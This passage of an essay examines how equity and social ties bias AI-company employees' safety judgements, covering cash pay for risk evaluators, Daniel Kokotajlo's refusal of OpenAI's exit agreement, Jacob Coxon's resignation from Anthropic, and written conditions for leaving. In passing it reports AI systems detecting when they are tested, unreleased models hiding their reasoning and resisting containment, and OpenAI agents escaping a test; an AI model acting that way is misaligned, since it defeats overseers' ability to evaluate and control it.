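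Thomas thought the distortions from a person's social and professional surroundings were "vastly larger" than those from owning shares. Living in Berkeley or San Francisco, for example, might affect someone's views on AI ten times as much. Thomas admitted to other biases, including the comfort of a stable, prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

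Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to be doubtful. The experiments support both. Agents on a fixed fee were biased towards the person they worked for, which fits Thomas's view that belonging to a group matters more than pay. But they also badly underestimated their own bias, so someone who has never noticed their shares influencing them has only weak evidence that the shares don't. The point about colleagues' pledges isn't very reassuring either, because the pledges make Thomas's own shares unimportant only by giving Thomas a much larger reason to want the company to do well.

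At Anthropic the two influences are also hard to separate, because someone who turned down equity would still spend every day with people whose wealth depends on the share price. One commenter sensibly concluded that people should refuse the equity and also plan explicitly how to resist their colleagues' influence, and added that the same goes for pessimists who mostly talk to other pessimists. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

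Giving up shares would do little to reduce some people's conflicts of interest. Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky discussed his wife's stake in the company in the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, whether or not she owned shares, and he said the conflict "isn't going away". He could instead point to his job, which gave him no authority over grants. Limiting what a conflicted person can decide is often easier than removing the conflict, but it doesn't work for someone whose job is to make those decisions.

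### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The same concern had earlier led a critic to propose that companies pay their risk evaluators entirely in cash. Companies give equity even to these staff, who judge whether a new model is safe to train or release. The equity will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so evaluators may lose a great deal of money by raising the alarm.

An AI company could pay its evaluators in cash instead of equity at modest cost. One commenter estimated that large AI companies were paying mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At those rates, replacing equity with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but under $30 million for 50 evaluators. Anthropic, which had $131 billion in cash before its offering, could easily afford that.

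Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Senior executives have the most influence over whether to release a model and are the least likely to give up their shares. A company would also have to make up the full value of the lost equity. Carlsmith pointed out that if safety staff earned less, researchers who care about both safety and money would be more likely to choose capabilities work. Even a generous cash payment can end up worth far less than the shares it replaced. An evaluator who took $500,000 in cash instead of shares that later rose tenfold would end up $4.5 million poorer than a colleague who took the shares, and future candidates for the job would know about the difference.

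The main objection is that people are more persuaded by a warning when the person giving it stands to lose money, as a shareholder does by saying that a model is too dangerous to release. Colleagues may also listen more readily to an ordinary employee than to someone with a separate contract who seems to belong to a rival group.

The table gives an invented example in which one model in ten is dangerous. The shareholder is slower to warn, whether or not the model is dangerous.

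| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after a warning | 77% | 50% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after no warning | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The shareholder's warnings are more convincing, but the shareholder misses four dangerous models in ten, while the evaluator paid in cash misses one. If the company holds back any model with more than a 30% chance of being dangerous, cash pay is better, because the company then stops nine dangerous models in ten instead of six. If the company requires a 60% chance, it ignores every warning from the evaluator paid in cash, so the shareholder does more good. The choice therefore depends on whether the bigger problem is evaluators failing to warn or companies ignoring their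 warnings.

The person who raised the objection still favoured paying evaluators in cash. Another commenter said that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then follow rules it had set beforehand, so that nobody's loyalty or sacrifice affected the result. The objector agreed but didn't expect real companies to be that well run.

The effect of owning shares on a speaker's credibility also depends on the audience. Many outsiders believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive, so a warning from someone with no shares is probably more convincing to the public. Inside the company, owning shares may help, because the speaker can tell colleagues that the decision will cost everyone in the room money, including the speaker. Paying evaluators in cash would not make them neutral, as the agents on a fixed fee showed. An evaluator who works inside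 the company but for another employer avoids more of the pressure, although the company can still decide how much access to allow.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, meaning the rules and institutions that could keep AI safe. *OpenAI Exodus* records that he quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI). When he left, he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The equity was worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo wrote that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, but that they were doing fine.

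The terms became public the following month. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), had seen the agreement. It banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned. Departing staff had 60 days to decide. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the events where they could sell their equity, so even those who kept it had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

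In *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Getahun reports that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The threat could keep people quiet even if nobody carried it out. William Saunders, the alignment researcher who later wrote about when to release dangerous models, left that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content, bound by an agreement or private.

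After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. Kokotajlo's decision may therefore have cost him nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

He used his freedom to speak in June 2024, when he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI without retaliation. According to OnLabor, nine current and former OpenAI employees criticised the company for "recklessly racing" to build AGI. That August, he said that nearly half the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

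One commenter asked whether the former employee's speaking freely was worth more than the good he could have done with the money. At $5,500 a life, $2 million would save about 364 people. Speaking out would do more good than that if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 23 million. Nobody can measure whether it did, but it's plausible because it ended an agreement that kept other former staff quiet. Another commenter offered to help raise money to repay part of what he had given up, so that the next person facing the same choice would have less to fear.

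### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. Employees' shares didn't begin to vest until they had stayed for six months, so he received none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but that doesn't explain what he said. In principle he could have gained from damaging a competitor, but his resignation message accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and the ban he later protested for would hurt OpenAI too. Readers still needed to know about the equity, which may have made it easier for him to afford to leave.

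Coxon was acting on a prediction. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, for example by skipping oversight steps. He also thought colleagues sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify hurrying. Another reason was that AI systems now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes tests less informative.

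*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted stricter rules, so Coxon probably gave the idea publicity rather than creating it. Amodei also called for a slower pace that month, but he gave other reasons.

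### What leaving and staying achieved

Kokotajlo's departure had the clearer result, because it led OpenAI to change its contracts, but Coxon's drew far more attention. Neither has visibly slowed a company down, and a single resignation is unlikely to.

The people who stayed say they can do things from inside that Coxon and Kokotajlo no longer can. Hubinger and Marks still work on alignment with access to Anthropic's models. Thomas argues for decisions that would cost the company money. 80,000 Hours says that employees can raise concerns and help a company take safety seriously, and that managers listen more to people who are good at their jobs. It also warns that these efforts often make no difference or backfire, and shouldn't be a main reason for taking a job.

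Outsiders can't easily compare the effects of resigning with those of arguing from inside, because resignations are public and most internal arguments are secret. An employee who persuades a company to delay a release may never be able to say so. But secrecy also makes it hard to notice when employees who believe they are influential achieve nothing. Someone who stays in order to have influence should be able to name, at least privately, a decision they changed.

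Coxon's warning also gained force when Hubinger and Marks agreed with him while still employed by the company. A former employee of four months is easy to dismiss on his own. This fits the idea that people take warnings more seriously when the speaker risks something by giving them. Hubinger and Marks might have said nothing that week if Coxon hadn't resigned, so his leaving and their staying probably had more effect together than either would have had alone.

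An employee who leaves loses access to the company's models and to colleagues, and the decision may be hard to undo. Staying keeps the option to leave later, but that option is useful only to someone who would use it. High pay and rules that reward people for staying longer lead some employees to stay after they think they should go. 80,000 Hours calls these "golden handcuffs".

### Deciding in advance when to leave

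In 2025, Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky at what level of AI capability Anthropic should stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that capability alone would not decide it and that he didn't think he could draw a line in advance. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of the project. If he was unsure what it wanted, he would ask what stopping would achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or laugh.

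That is a reasonable answer, but hard for an employee to apply. By November 2026, unreleased models had reportedly hidden their reasoning and proved difficult to contain. An employee could see this as a concrete sign of bad intent or as inconclusive. Anthropic's shares were beginning to trade that month, which gave its staff a strong reason to prefer the second reading.

An employee can reduce this freedom of interpretation by writing down, before starting or at the next quiet moment, what would make them leave. The best conditions are events that someone else could check, such as the company releasing a model over its safety team's written objection, abandoning a particular commitment, or moving the employee from safety work to something that mainly speeds up AI. The last condition is worth including because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies, during hiring, encouraging applicants for safety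 roles to try other jobs.

Written conditions for leaving guard against lowering one's standards a little each time the company does something new. They fail if they are too vague, or if the danger takes a form nobody listed. A company can also have a good reason for a decision that meets one of the conditions, and an employee with shares will find such reasons easy to believe. It helps to add a short list of what must remain true for the job to be worth doing, such as that one is still working on the problem one came to work on, because an event nobody foresaw may make one of those statements false. Giving a copy to a friend makes it harder to rewrite the list later.

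Conditions for leaving are useless to someone who can't afford to leave. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or if its shares lost their value. An employee with $360,000 in savings outside the company could live for three years on $120,000 a year, but for less than 11 months on $400,000 a year. Savings invested in other AI companies offer less protection, since an industry-wide slowdown would reduce their value too.

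Someone with low living costs doesn't need the next payment but can still want it. With a $5 million grant that vests evenly over four years, leaving a month earlier always costs about $104,000, so there is no cheap time to leave. A frugal person may find it even harder to leave if they plan to give the money away, because they can then think of each month's shares as lives saved. Saving also doesn't prevent the loss of friends, status and interesting work, which Thomas thought mattered more than equity.

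The employee should also ask somebody with no stake in the answer to redo the estimate. Before asking, the employee should list the weaknesses in their own case, since doing this reduced bias in the Babcock experiments, while merely knowing about the bias did not. The outsider should then estimate how the job changes the risk before seeing the employee's figure, so that it doesn't influence theirs. If the two disagree about whether the job raises or lowers the risk, the case for the job rests on the employee's own judgement, which is the part most open to bias.

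Finding such an outsider may be difficult. Many people who understand AI risk own AI shares, want a job at one of the companies, or work for charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. Others have friends and reputations tied to the view that nobody should work at these companies. Confidentiality rules may also keep the employee from sharing the most important facts. An employee who chooses an adviser after forming a view can pick one who will agree, so it is better to name the adviser in advance, and to choose two with different views if possible.

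The employee should repeat the estimate at fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and not on the days when shares vest. This helps them notice gradual changes in the company's conduct or in their own opinions. It also keeps them from repeating the estimate until it favours staying. If each estimate is as likely to favour staying as leaving, someone who makes up to four estimates, stopping at the first that favours staying, will get one about 94% of the time. This bias is related to the optimizer's curse, and the employee can remove it by following a rule that the scheduled estimate counts, whatever the result.

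Regular reviews can become routine, with the employee copying out the last answer. This is less likely if the outsider starts from a blank page each time. Six months is also a long time in this industry, so any event on the written list should trigger a review at once. Otherwise, an employee whose review fell in May 2026 would not have looked at the question again until November, months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test.
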